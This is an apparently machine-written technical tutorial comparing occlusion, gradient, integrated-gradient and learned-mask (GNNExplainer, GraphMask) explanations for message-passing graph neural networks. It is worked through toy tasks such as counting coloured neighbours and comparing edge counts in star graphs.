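# Occlusion, masking and gradient explanations for message-passing graph networks

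## How a message-passing network computes, and two ways to score an edge

A graph is a set of nodes with edges that link pairs of them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds; in a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Each node usually has features, a list of numbers that might encode an atom's element or the words in a paper. Cora, a citation network used throughout this field, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 links and 1,433 word features per paper in the version that Kipf and Welling used in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016). The task is to sort the papers into seven classes.

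A graph neural network is a function that takes such a graph and returns a prediction about one node, one possible link or the whole graph. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit known examples. Most graph neural networks are message-passing networks, in which each node repeatedly updates its state using messages from its neighbours. People who use the predictions, for example to screen drug candidates, often want to know which edges, such as chemical bonds or citations, a prediction depended on. One family of methods removes edges or nodes, wholly or partly, and measures how the output changes. Another differentiates the output with respect to the edges or nodes. The two can give identical or very different scores, depending on how the network computes.

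### From one layer to a computation graph

At least eight earlier models fit a single scheme, which Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, wrote down. A layer has three steps. Every neighbour u of a node v produces a message, which may depend on the states of both nodes and on any features of the edge between them. Node v adds up the messages. An update function then turns the sum and v's old state into v's new state:

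$$m_v^{(k)} = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, h_u^{(k-1)}, e_{uv}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = U\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, m_v^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $h_v^{(0)}$ is the list of v's features, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $e_{uv}$ holds the edge's features, and M and U are learned functions. To make a prediction about a whole graph, a readout function pools the final states of all the nodes, for example by averaging them. Summing the messages suits graphs because their nodes have no natural order, and a sum is the same in any order.

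Four variants recur in work on explanations:

- A sum-aggregating network multiplies each neighbour's state by a weight matrix, adds up the results and applies an activation function, typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
- The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling multiplies the message from u to v by $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ is a node's number of neighbours plus one, because every node also sends a message to itself.
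- The graph attention network (GAT) multiplies each message by a learned attention weight, which depends on the states of the two nodes. The weights that arrive at one node add up to one.
- The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds $(1+\epsilon)$ times the node's own state to a plain sum over the neighbours, then passes the total through a small neural network of its own.

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced GIN and worked out what information each way of pooling loses. A sum can preserve how many neighbours of each kind there are. A mean preserves only the proportions, so two red neighbours look the same as four, and a maximum preserves only which kinds are present. According to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), nothing has displaced the plain sum in routine use. The plain sum is also convenient for explanations,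 because deleting an edge has the same effect as silencing its message. These operations differ in a GCN or a GAT, where the coefficient on one message depends on which other edges exist.

How far does information travel? Take five nodes in a row,

a – t – b – c – d,

and suppose that the prediction concerns t and that each node keeps its own state as well as adding up its neighbours'. After one layer the state of t depends on the features of a, t and b. In that same layer, b has taken in the features of c, and c those of d. So after two layers t also depends on c, and after three on d. The nodes whose features can reach t form its receptive field, which grows by one hop per layer. With two layers, no change to the features of d can move the prediction at t.

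The receptive field shows which nodes matter but not how their information reaches t. Unrolling the network shows the routes by giving each node a separate copy for every layer that uses it. In the two-layer case, the final state $t^{(2)}$ takes in $t^{(1)}$, $a^{(1)}$ and $b^{(1)}$. In turn, $t^{(1)}$ takes in the features of a, t and b; $a^{(1)}$ takes in those of a and t; and $b^{(1)}$ takes in those of t, b and c. This unrolled network is the computation graph of t. All its connections point from one layer to the next, so it has no cycles, although in the original graph information can go to a neighbour and come straight back.

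An undirected edge consists of two arcs, one in each direction. Leaving aside each node's link to itself, the second layer uses the arcs a→t and b→t, and the first layer uses those two again, plus t→a, t→b and c→b. Counting an arc once for each layer that uses it gives seven arc copies from three edges. The edges a–t and t–b, which touch the target, have three copies each, b–c has one, and c–d has none.

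Without each node's link to itself, the features of t reach $t^{(2)}$ only by a round trip through a or b, and the features of a do not reach it at all, because no two-step route from a ends at t. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) uses this simpler form for its proofs.

### Taking an edge away, or differentiating by it

Write $\Phi(G)$ for the number under explanation. It is usually the score of the predicted class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The occlusion score of an edge e is the output with the edge minus the output without it:

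$$\mathrm{Occ}(e) = \Phi(G) - \Phi(G \setminus e)$$

A positive score means that the edge supported the prediction. Occlusion comes from image recognition, where Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball in the same picture stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". Graphs need no grey filler, since a graph minus an edge is still a graph, but removing an edge can be a more drastic change. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) raised this objection early on: an image hardly changes its meaning when one pixel does, whereas removing a bond can turn a molecule into a different one or into something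 chemically impossible.

The edge gradient needs a small device first. An unweighted edge is either there or not, and one cannot differentiate with respect to a yes or a no. So one attaches to each edge a gate $\omega_e$, a number that multiplies the messages along it. Existing edges have $\omega_e = 1$, and for a sum network $\omega_e = 0$ is the same as deletion. The edge gradient is the slope of the output at the intact graph:

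$$\mathrm{Grad}(e) = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \omega_e}\bigg|_{\omega_e = 1}$$

If both arcs of an undirected edge share a gate, the edge's gradient is the sum of the gradients of its two arcs. Occlusion scores do not generally add this way, because the effect of removing one arc can depend on whether the other is present.

Now let a single gate move from 0 to 1 while all the others stay at 1. The occlusion score is the total rise of $\Phi$ over that stretch:

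$$\mathrm{Occ}(e) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \omega_e}\, d\omega_e$$

Because the stretch has length one, the total rise is also the average slope. Occlusion therefore gives the average slope between two graphs, and the edge gradient gives the slope at one end. The two are equal whenever $\Phi$ is a straight line in $\omega_e$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple example where they differ, the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, but setting $x$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

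Similar reasoning applies to node features. In linear models, people have long inspected each coefficient multiplied by its feature's value. Gradient × Input extends this to neural networks by multiplying the derivative of $\Phi$ with respect to a feature by the feature's value. A gate has the value 1, so the edge gradient equals the edge's Gradient × Input score.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, add up slopes along a path instead of taking one. The path is a straight line from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, to the actual input. With gates on edges the natural baseline is the graph with all its edges switched off, and the score becomes

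$$\mathrm{IG}(e) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \omega_e}\bigg|_{\text{all gates at } \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

This closely resembles the integral for occlusion, except that all the gates open together here, whereas occlusion moves one gate and leaves the rest at 1. Opening them together guarantees completeness, which means that the scores of all the edges add up to $\Phi$ of the actual graph minus $\Phi$ of the graph without edges. Occlusion scores are not guaranteed to add up this way.

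Another function from the same paper, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, shows how the methods can disagree. With $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients attribute the whole change of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. Gradient × Input gives the same scores in this case. Occlusion gives 1 to each input, since removing either brings the output down to zero, so its scores add up to twice the actual change. Neither answer is wrong, because occlusion measures whether the output depends on each input being present, while the gradient scores reflect that only $x_1$ limits the output.

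### A mask found by optimisation

Occlusion as defined above removes one edge at a time, so it misses some evidence. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an edge that matters only because it forms a cycle with another path. The method looks for a small subgraph that is enough on its own to preserve the prediction. Formally, the subgraph should have the most mutual information with the predicted label, meaning that it should leave the least uncertainty about that label.

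A graph has exponentially many subgraphs, so checking them all is out of the question. GNNExplainer lets each gate take any value between 0 and 1 and improves all the gates together by gradient descent. In the form that common software uses, as He and colleagues set it out, it minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(Y, \Phi(G_\Omega)\big) + \alpha \sum_e \omega_e + \beta H(\Omega)$$

where $\Omega$ is the whole set of gates and $G_\Omega$ the graph with those gates applied. The first term is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the masked graph gives less probability to the original prediction Y. The second charges a price $\alpha$ for every unit of gate left open, which keeps the explanation small. The third is the average entropy of the gates. A gate's entropy is highest at one half and zero at 0 and 1, so this term favours clear decisions. After training, a threshold removes the edges with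 low values.

A short calculation shows how the descent proceeds. Take a prediction with two classes, where the predicted one has probability $p = \sigma(\Phi)$, with $\sigma$ the sigmoid function that squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. The cross-entropy is then $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to a gate is

$$-(1-p)\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \omega_e}$$

Without the entropy term, each step opens the gates for which $(1-p)\,\partial\Phi/\partial\omega_e$ exceeds $\alpha$ and closes the others. The entropy term has almost no effect near one half, where the gates start on average, but later speeds each gate towards 0 or 1, whichever its first step favoured.

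The learned mask is therefore hard to classify as either an occlusion or a gradient method. Like occlusion, it removes edges, many at once and gradually, but it uses edge gradients to choose which ones. These gradients are computed at the current mask and would match those at the intact graph only by coincidence. The search also isn't guaranteed to find the best subgraph. Ying and colleagues derive their objective under a convexity assumption (roughly, that the landscape has a single valley), which they note fails for neural networks. They report that minimising the objective often led to good explanations anyway.

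The methods also require quite different amounts of compute. A forward pass is one run of the network. A backward pass computes the derivatives of the output with respect to every gate and feature in one sweep, using compute comparable to a few forward passes.

| Method | Work for one prediction |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | one forward pass on the intact graph, then one per edge |
| Edge gradient, Gradient × Input | one forward and one backward pass for all edges together |
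| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| GNNExplainer | 100 to 300 rounds of forward and backward passes |

The range for integrated gradients is the number of steps Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed to bring the approximation within 5%, though a translation model took up to 1,000. The range for GNNExplainer is the number of training rounds Ying and colleagues used. Occlusion is slow on a large graph because it needs a forward pass for each edge, and Cora has 5,429 links. But in a sum network, only the edges in a node's computation graph can affect the prediction about that node, and a molecule with thirty bonds needs 31 forward passes, fewer than a learned mask takes. The best argument for an optimised mask is that occlusion cannot practically test every combination of edges, since thirty bonds make 435 pairs and about a billion subsets.

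### One score per edge, or one per layer

In the row of five nodes, the two-layer network used the edge t–b three times, as b→t in both layers and as t→b in the first. An input-level explanation gives the edge one score for all three uses. A layerwise explanation attaches a separate gate $\omega_e^{(\ell)}$ in each layer $\ell$ and scores the uses separately. The paper by He and colleagues treats the two as distinct problems and reports different results for them.

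By the chain rule, the input-level gradient of an edge is the sum of its layerwise gradients, all taken at the intact graph. Occlusion scores need not add up this way. Deleting t–b from the graph removes all three uses of the edge at once, including the walk in which the features of t go out along the edge in the first layer and return along it in the second. Closing one layerwise gate at a time breaks that walk twice, once in each layer, so the sum of the layerwise scores counts it twice.

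The choice between input-level and layerwise scores depends on who wants the explanation. A chemist who wants to know whether a bond matters needs an input-level score, because a bond in a molecule can't be present in one layer and absent in another. Layerwise scores describe the network's computation and can show the path along which evidence reached the target, which a single score per edge may hide.

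GNNExplainer is an input-level method. Ying and colleagues describe its explanation as a subgraph of the computation graph, which can mislead because the mask is a single matrix with one entry per pair of nodes, shared by every layer. He and colleagues therefore had to build a layerwise version for their comparisons. A GAT, by contrast, produces separate attention weights in every layer, so Ying and colleagues averaged them across layers to get one number per edge for a baseline.

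### How the methods reached graphs

Gradient explanations of graph networks predate the papers usually cited for them. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicted whether a molecule is active against a given biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs together for −3%. In a related network, several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully mix the features of atoms and pairs.

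Systematic work began in 2019 with *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, in which Pope, Kolouri and colleagues adapted gradient saliency and several related techniques from image networks to graph networks. Their heat maps covered nodes, not edges, and the gradient version discarded negative values, so it showed only evidence for a class. They evaluated the maps by occlusion, which meant hiding parts of the graph and measuring the effect. This was an early form of what later benchmarks call deletion fidelity.

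Baldassarre and Azizpour compared methods on a toy disease that spreads by one step along certain edges. When they used plain sensitivity analysis, which squares the gradient, to explain why a healthy node became infected, much of the weight fell on the node itself, because it would have ended up sicker if it had started sicker. That correctly describes the gradient, but few people would call the node's initial state the cause of its infection. Baldassarre and Azizpour also noticed that when edges carry no features, or all carry the same ones, a gradient with respect to the input assigns the edges no importance, even though their presence is informative. To address this, they collected scores from the intermediate message-passing steps. The gate $\omega_e$ is another solution, since it gives every edge a number to differentiate with respect to.

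Ying and colleagues were more sceptical of gradients. They argued that for discrete inputs, such as the presence of an edge, a derivative can be very large over a very small interval and therefore be a poor guide to the effect of removing the edge. In their 2019 experiments on synthetic graphs with planted patterns, GNNExplainer beat a gradient baseline and an attention baseline by 17.1% on average in explanation accuracy. That ranking has not held up well in later comparisons, which He and colleagues reviewed in 2025. They describe gradient saliency as a consistently strong baseline that often outperforms more elaborate methods.

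## A one-layer network that counts neighbours

In the simplest test case, a network decides whether a node has more red or blue neighbours. Lukas Faber, Amin Moghaddam and Roger Wattenhofer devised this negative-evidence task in 2021 as one of three synthetic benchmarks for explanation methods. It is useful because the right explanation is known in advance. If the answer is "red", edges to red neighbours are evidence for it, edges to blue neighbours are evidence against it, and edges to grey neighbours are irrelevant.

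He and colleagues reran the task in 2025. They generated four graphs for training and one for testing. Each graph had 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 blue and the rest grey. Their network has one linear layer that sums over the neighbours and ignores the node's own colour. It classified every test node correctly.

The network also has no bias term, meaning no constant added to the output. It therefore needs a positive weight for one colour and a negative weight for the other to be able to give both answers. A network with a bias could answer "blue" by default and respond only to red neighbours. An explanation method that assigned no importance to the blue neighbours would then describe the network correctly but score badly against the expected answer. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) lists this among the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues wanted their benchmarks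 to avoid.

### Four methods, one set of scores

Take a node t with three red neighbours, one blue and two grey. Suppose that the network has learned the simplest correct rule, with a weight of 1 for red, −1 for blue and 0 for grey, and write $c_u$ for the weight that goes with the colour of neighbour u. With a gate on every edge, the output is

$$\Phi = \sum_{u \in N(t)} \omega_u c_u$$

With all the gates at 1, this gives 3 − 1 = 2, so the probability of "red" is σ(2), about 0.88. Only the arcs that point into t matter, and the network uses each of them once, so input-level and layerwise explanations are the same here.

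Deleting a red edge lowers the output from 2 to 1, so its occlusion score is 1. Deleting the blue edge raises the output to 3, for a score of −1, and deleting a grey edge leaves it unchanged, for a score of 0. The edge gradient is the derivative of the sum with respect to $\omega_u$, which is $c_u$, so it gives the same three scores. Integrated gradients average this derivative as the gates open together, and because the derivative is constant, they also give the same scores.

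To apply Gradient × Input to the node features, we encode red as (1, 0, 0), blue as (0, 1, 0) and grey as (0, 0, 1). The derivative of the output with respect to any neighbour's features is the list of weights, (1, −1, 0). Multiplying each weight by the matching feature and adding the products gives 1 for a red neighbour, −1 for a blue one and 0 for a grey one.

The multiplication is essential because the derivative alone is (1, −1, 0) for every neighbour, whatever its colour. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments, one returning 1.05 times the money put in and the other 10 times. The second has the larger derivative, so the next dollar should go there. But if someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000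 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. Edge gradients avoid this complication because every gate has the value 1.

Ancona and colleagues prove that in any linear model, occlusion, Gradient × Input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all give each input its coefficient times its value, so the scores of any group of inputs add up to the effect of removing the whole group. At node t, removing two red edges and the blue one lowers the output from 2 to 1, and their scores add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Outside linear models, no method that gives each input a single number can do this for groups of every size, because those numbers can't represent joint effects.

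Trained networks sometimes come close to the linear case. Ancona and colleagues found that, on a very shallow network that classified film reviews, the scores from all the methods agreed and added up correctly for groups of almost any size. The network treated each word more or less independently of its context.

A small departure from linearity is enough to make the methods give different results. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, built a variant of GIN that uses $z + \theta z^2$ instead of ReLU as its activation function. With one such layer, the slope changes at a steady rate along the path of integrated gradients, so the slope at the midpoint exactly equals the average. The slope at the end, which Gradient × Input uses, generally does not. With L layers, computing the exact average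 takes $2^{L-1}$ evaluations of the slope.

### What a learned mask keeps

GNNExplainer gives a different answer at node t, and the difference is not due to approximation error. Proposition 4.1 of He and colleagues states that, for a network with one linear layer, the subgraph that has the highest mutual information with the prediction consists of the edges whose contribution $c_u$ is positive. The proof takes three steps.

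1. The mutual information is $H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S)$, the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once the network sees only the subgraph $G_S$. The trained network is fixed, so the first term is a constant. The best subgraph is the one that makes the second term smallest.
2. He and colleagues write the second term as $-\log \sigma(z_S)$, where $z_S$ is the output on the subgraph and the original prediction is the positive class. This quantity falls whenever $z_S$ rises, so the best subgraph is the one with the largest output.
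3. The output $z_S$ is the sum of $c_u$ over the edges in the subgraph. Adding an edge with a positive $c_u$ always raises it, and adding one with a negative $c_u$ always lowers it, whatever other edges are there. The largest output therefore comes from keeping every positive edge and dropping every negative one.

The second step measures how surprising the original label is, which is not quite the same as uncertainty, because a network that was sure of the opposite class would also have little uncertainty. Even so, a subgraph with only the blue edge can't have the lowest uncertainty. The original output was positive, so the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones in total, and no subgraph can push the output as far below zero as the positive edges push it above.

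GNNExplainer uses gates between 0 and 1 instead of whole edges, but the result here is the same. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a gate is $-(1-p)\,c_u$, which has the same sign at every mask, so gradient descent moves each coloured edge's gate steadily towards either 0 or 1. The convexity assumption of Ying and colleagues also holds in this case, since $-\log\sigma$ of a weighted sum is a convex function of the gates.

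At node t, the mask keeps the three red edges. The output on the masked graph is 3, and the probability of "red" is 0.95, compared with 0.88 on the real graph. The objective rewards a subgraph for increasing the network's confidence as well as for preserving its prediction.

The mask preserves the sign of each contribution but not its size. An edge that contributes 5 and an edge that contributes 0.2 both get a gate near 1. The mask also does not show how close the decision was. A node with three red neighbours and two blue ones has an output of 1 and a probability of 0.73, but its mask highlights only the three red edges, as it would if the node had no blue neighbours. This is acceptable by the standard of Ying and colleagues, who wanted a small subgraph that is sufficient for the prediction, because such a subgraph does not include the blue edges. But anyone who reads the mask as a ranking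 of what influenced the network will miss the blue edges.

### What the penalties do to irrelevant edges

A grey edge contributes nothing, so removing it doesn't change the cross-entropy. With the cross-entropy alone, its gate would stay at its initial value, which averages one half. Blue gates would be at 0, grey gates around one half and red gates near 1, so a careful reader could in principle tell the three kinds apart.

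The size penalty removes this distinction. It adds the constant α to the derivative for every gate, and at a grey edge nothing opposes it, so the gate falls to 0, as the blue edge's gate does. Edges that are evidence against the prediction then get the same gate value as edges that provide no evidence. Faber and colleagues had already noticed in 2021 that GNNExplainer fails to separate the two, and He and colleagues' analysis explains why.

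The penalty can also close gates on edges that do support the prediction. A gate opens only while $(1-p)\,c_u$ exceeds α, and $1-p$ shrinks as the network becomes more confident. With contributions of 1 and the α of 0.001 that He and colleagues used for this task, gates stop opening once the masked output reaches ln 999, about 6.9. For a node with ten red neighbours and no blue ones, the gates would sum to 6.9 instead of 10. The sign rule of Proposition 4.1 is therefore exact only for the objective without penalties, and holds approximately when α is small.

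He and colleagues switched off the entropy penalty for this experiment. On average the penalty only makes the gates move faster, but individual gates start somewhat above or below one half, and there it can outweigh the size penalty. For example, suppose a graph has six edges and the settings are the PyTorch Geometric library's defaults, α = 0.005 and β = 1. If the gate of a grey edge starts at 0.6, the entropy penalty pushes it up at a rate of ln(1.5)/6, about 0.068, while the size penalty pushes it down at only 0.005. The gate of an irrelevant edge could therefore finish near 1 by chance. The risk is smaller on large graphs because the entropy penalty is an average over all the edges, so each edge's share is smaller.

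### Measuring the match

To test the sign rule, He and colleagues introduced a baseline called Positive Gradients. It gives an edge a score of 1 if its gradient exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold is zero in most of their experiments, but here they set it to 0.001, the same value as α, because the gradients of grey edges in the trained network are very close to zero but not exactly zero.

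They compared the explanations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and does not depend on their overall scale. The similarity between GNNExplainer's mask and Positive Gradients averaged 0.9979 over the test nodes, with a standard deviation of 0.0029, so the two agreed almost completely. A similarity around 0.7 would mean little, because at node t even a mask that kept all six edges would have a similarity of 0.71 with the correct one.

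He and colleagues chose conditions to suit the proposition, with a small α, no entropy term and a learning rate of 0.5 to make sure that the optimisation converged. The result therefore mostly confirms that gradient descent finds the optimum described in the proof. They extend the proof to any edge whose gradient keeps its sign as its gate moves from 0 to 1, but nothing guarantees this in deeper networks, so the rule may not hold there.

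### Training a second mask for the opposite class

The proof also suggests how to recover the evidence against a prediction. GNNExplainer requires a target label, which Ying and colleagues noted need not be the one the network predicted. In a two-class task, the probability of "blue" is σ(−Φ), so switching the target to "blue" reverses the sign of every contribution. The new mask keeps the blue edge and drops the red ones. Subtracting it from the original mask gives signed scores.

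| Edge from t to | Occlusion and gradient scores | Mask for "red" | Mask for "blue" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each red neighbour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the blue neighbour | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| each grey neighbour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When He and colleagues did this for every test node, the difference between the two masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9741 (standard deviation 0.0315) with the raw edge gradients.

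This figure overstates how well the learned mask performs, because the task hardly tests whether a method recovers the size of a contribution. Every red neighbour counts the same, so scores of 1, −1 and 0 capture nearly everything. Suppose instead that three edges contributed 5, 0.2 and −1. The two masks would still yield 1, 1 and −1, and the similarity with the gradients would drop to about 0.70. The second mask restores the sign of the evidence against the prediction, but neither mask gives any information about size. The procedure also takes two full optimisations, whereas a single backward pass gives the edge gradients with both sign and size. It is therefore more useful for showing what the mask leaves out than as an explanation method.

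### Three colours

He and colleagues repeated the experiment with red, blue and green nodes and a network that chooses among three classes. The mask matched Positive Gradients as closely as before, at 0.9977 ± 0.0038, but the edge gradients no longer gave negative scores to neighbours of the other colours. They attribute this change to the network now being able to learn the evidence for each class separately.

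The two-colour network has a single output, so evidence for blue is also evidence against red. A three-class network has three scores, and in the simplest solution each score counts the neighbours of its own colour. Node t then has scores of 3 for red, 1 for blue and 0 for green. Deleting the blue edge leaves the red score at 3, so both the occlusion score and the gradient of that edge are zero.

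Yet the blue edge still lowers the probability of "red", because the network computes each class's probability from the scores of all the classes. Deleting the edge raises the probability of "red" from 84% to 91%, so occlusion would give the edge a negative score if it were applied to the probability. GNNExplainer's cross-entropy also depends on the probability, so the optimisation closes the blue gate. The resulting mask agrees with Positive Gradients, which gives the blue edge a score of 0 for a different reason.

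The sign of a gradient for one class score is partly arbitrary. Suppose each blue neighbour added −1 to the red score, 0 to the blue score and −1 to the green score, instead of 0, 1 and 0. All three scores would be lower by one for every blue neighbour, so the differences between them, and therefore every probability, would stay the same. But the blue edge would have a gradient of −1 for red instead of 0. Which version the network learns depends on training. He and colleagues trained their two-colour network with an L1 penalty, which increases with the absolute size of every weight. Such a penalty would favour 0, 1 and 0, because the absolute values of those weights have a smaller sum.

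Explaining the difference between two class scores removes the ambiguity. For red minus blue, node t has an output of 2 and the blue edge scores −1 in either version, as it did in the two-colour network. However, this requires choosing which rival class to compare with. The second mask requires the same choice, because with three classes "red" no longer has a single opposite.

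## Counting coloured edges: redundant evidence and saturated units

In a linear one-layer network, an edge to a red neighbour adds the same amount to the output whatever other edges the node has. With nonlinear units, that amount can depend on the other edges. Even with one ReLU unit and two edges, occlusion, gradients and masks can disagree, and in one case occlusion and gradients both miss the same thing.

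### When either edge is enough

Suppose a node receives the messages a and b over two edges and the output is min(1, a + b). A network can compute this with a single unit, as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses this function to show a weakness that occlusion and gradients share. When a = b = 1, the sum is 2, which exceeds the limit of 1. Removing either edge leaves a sum of 1 and an output of 1, so both occlusion scores are 0. Small changes to either message don't affect the output, so both gradients are also 0. But removing both edges lowers the output from 1 to 0.

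Here the unit is saturated (on a flat part of its curve) and the edges are redundant (either can stand in for the other). These are separate problems. Saturation alone makes only the gradient misleading, as in the one-input example from Sundararajan and colleagues. This can happen even where the curve isn't completely flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the slope is about 0.03 but setting x to zero lowers the output by 0.99.

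Integrated gradients, which average the slope as all the gates open together, do better on the redundant pair. When both gates are at α, the sum is 2α, so the output reaches its ceiling at α = ½. The slope for each edge is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each edge scores ½, and the two scores add up to the full change in output of 1.

With a learned mask, any two gates that add up to 1 preserve the output, and the size penalty is the same for all such pairs, including (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The entropy penalty then pushes the gates apart, and the random starting values determine which edge the mask keeps. Someone who sees only the mask would conclude that only one of the two identical edges mattered.

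### An edge that keeps a unit off

Now let the output be ReLU(a − b), with a = 1 and b = 2. The unit receives −1 and returns 0. Removing b raises the output to 1, so occlusion gives b a score of −1, which correctly shows that b suppresses the output. Removing a leaves the output at 0. Both gradients are 0 because the unit is off and a small change won't switch it on.

Integrated gradients fail here too. With both gates at α, the unit receives α − 2α = −α, so it stays off along the whole path and every gradient is 0. These zero attributions still satisfy completeness, because the output is 0 both with the two edges and without them. Opening only the gate of b while keeping a in place would reveal the effect, since the output falls from 1 to 0, but occlusion already makes this comparison.

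| | min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1 | ReLU(a − b) at a = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion scores of a and b | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Gradients | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients from no edges | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Smallest subgraph with the same output | either edge alone | no edges |
| Effect of removing both edges | output falls by 1 | none |

In *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call the second case a conflict between features. In their example, a unit estimates the risk of a heart attack. Chest pain raises the estimate, pain that worsens with breathing cancels the rise, and gradient methods then give both symptoms a score of zero. In the multilayer perceptrons they analysed, which have no graph, an average of 49% of neurons took part in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. They give no comparable count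 for message-passing networks, but those networks use the same units. He and colleagues restrict most of their proofs to linear networks partly because removing an edge can switch ReLU units on or off unpredictably, and a unit that is off hides the effect an edge would have on an active path.

### A star with coloured edges

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) introduces a test in which most of the evidence is redundant. Each graph is a star, with 6 to 12 outer nodes each joined to the centre by one coloured edge. A query names two colours, say black and blue, and the network predicts whether the black edges outnumber the blue ones. Every node starts with the same features, which encode the query. A single message-passing layer, with separate weights for each colour, sums the messages at the centre, and a small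 neural network turns the sum into an answer. The trained network gets every example right.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that to do that, it has to count all the black and blue edges and ignore the others. They therefore define the correct explanation as every black and blue edge. In a star with four black, two blue and three green edges, that is six edges.

Erasure search gives a much smaller explanation. It looks for the largest set of edges it can remove without changing the prediction. When the right answer is "yes", it removes everything except one black edge, because one black edge still outnumbers zero blue ones. When the right answer is "no", it removes every edge, since zero doesn't outnumber zero.

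Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias. The search starts from a known answer and finds an edge that reproduces it, but the network had to process the edges before it had an answer. Most of the same group had described the problem for text a few months earlier, in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020). In that paper, a network decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s, and erasure search attributes a "yes" to a single 8.

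The scores are precision, the share of the edges a method keeps that are in the correct set; recall, the share of the correct set that the method keeps; and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
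| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, each example optimised separately | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| GraphMask | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The information bottleneck, a method from image recognition, mixes noise into the messages and measures which ones the prediction does not depend on. Schlichtkrull and colleagues propose GraphMask. The top row is what one would expect from a search that keeps one edge out of six. In the star with four black and two blue edges, a single black edge has a precision of 100%, a recall of 16.7% and an F1 of 28.6%.

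GNNExplainer's result may seem odd, since it kept every red edge on the negative-evidence task. The difference probably comes from the networks. Unlike the linear network, the star network has a nonlinear stage after the sum and has learned to answer a yes-or-no question. One black edge and no blue ones already produce a clear "yes", so keeping more black edges gains almost nothing and still incurs the size penalty.

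### Is one edge the wrong answer?

The ranking in the table depends on which explanation one treats as correct. A single black edge is the kind of small, sufficient subgraph that GNNExplainer is designed to find, and it is easy to check by running the network on it. The six-edge answer shows which colour won only if the reader counts the edges.

For many tasks, there is a stronger reason to prefer the smallest explanation. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) consider classifiers that check whether a pattern exists, such as a certain group of atoms in a molecule. They prove that the smallest subgraph that yields a "yes" still yields it however much of the original graph is added back. One copy of the pattern is enough to establish the "yes", so the explanation doesn't need to list the others. The paper also shows that explanations meant to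 include every cause of a prediction can become prohibitively large.

Comparing two counts is a different kind of task. In the example star, adding the two blue edges back to the single black one changes the answer to "no". An explanation needs three black edges to keep the answer at "yes" whichever of the other edges are added back. Azzolin and colleagues call such a set a prime implicant. Changing the answer takes two removals, because two black edges do not outnumber two blue ones. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) asked how few words must be deleted from a text to flip a decision, although Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite it for erasure search.

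So the same prediction has defensible explanations with one, two, three or six edges. The first three contain only black edges, and the choice among the four black edges is arbitrary. Only the six-edge explanation, which identifies the edges the network has to read, includes blue edges.

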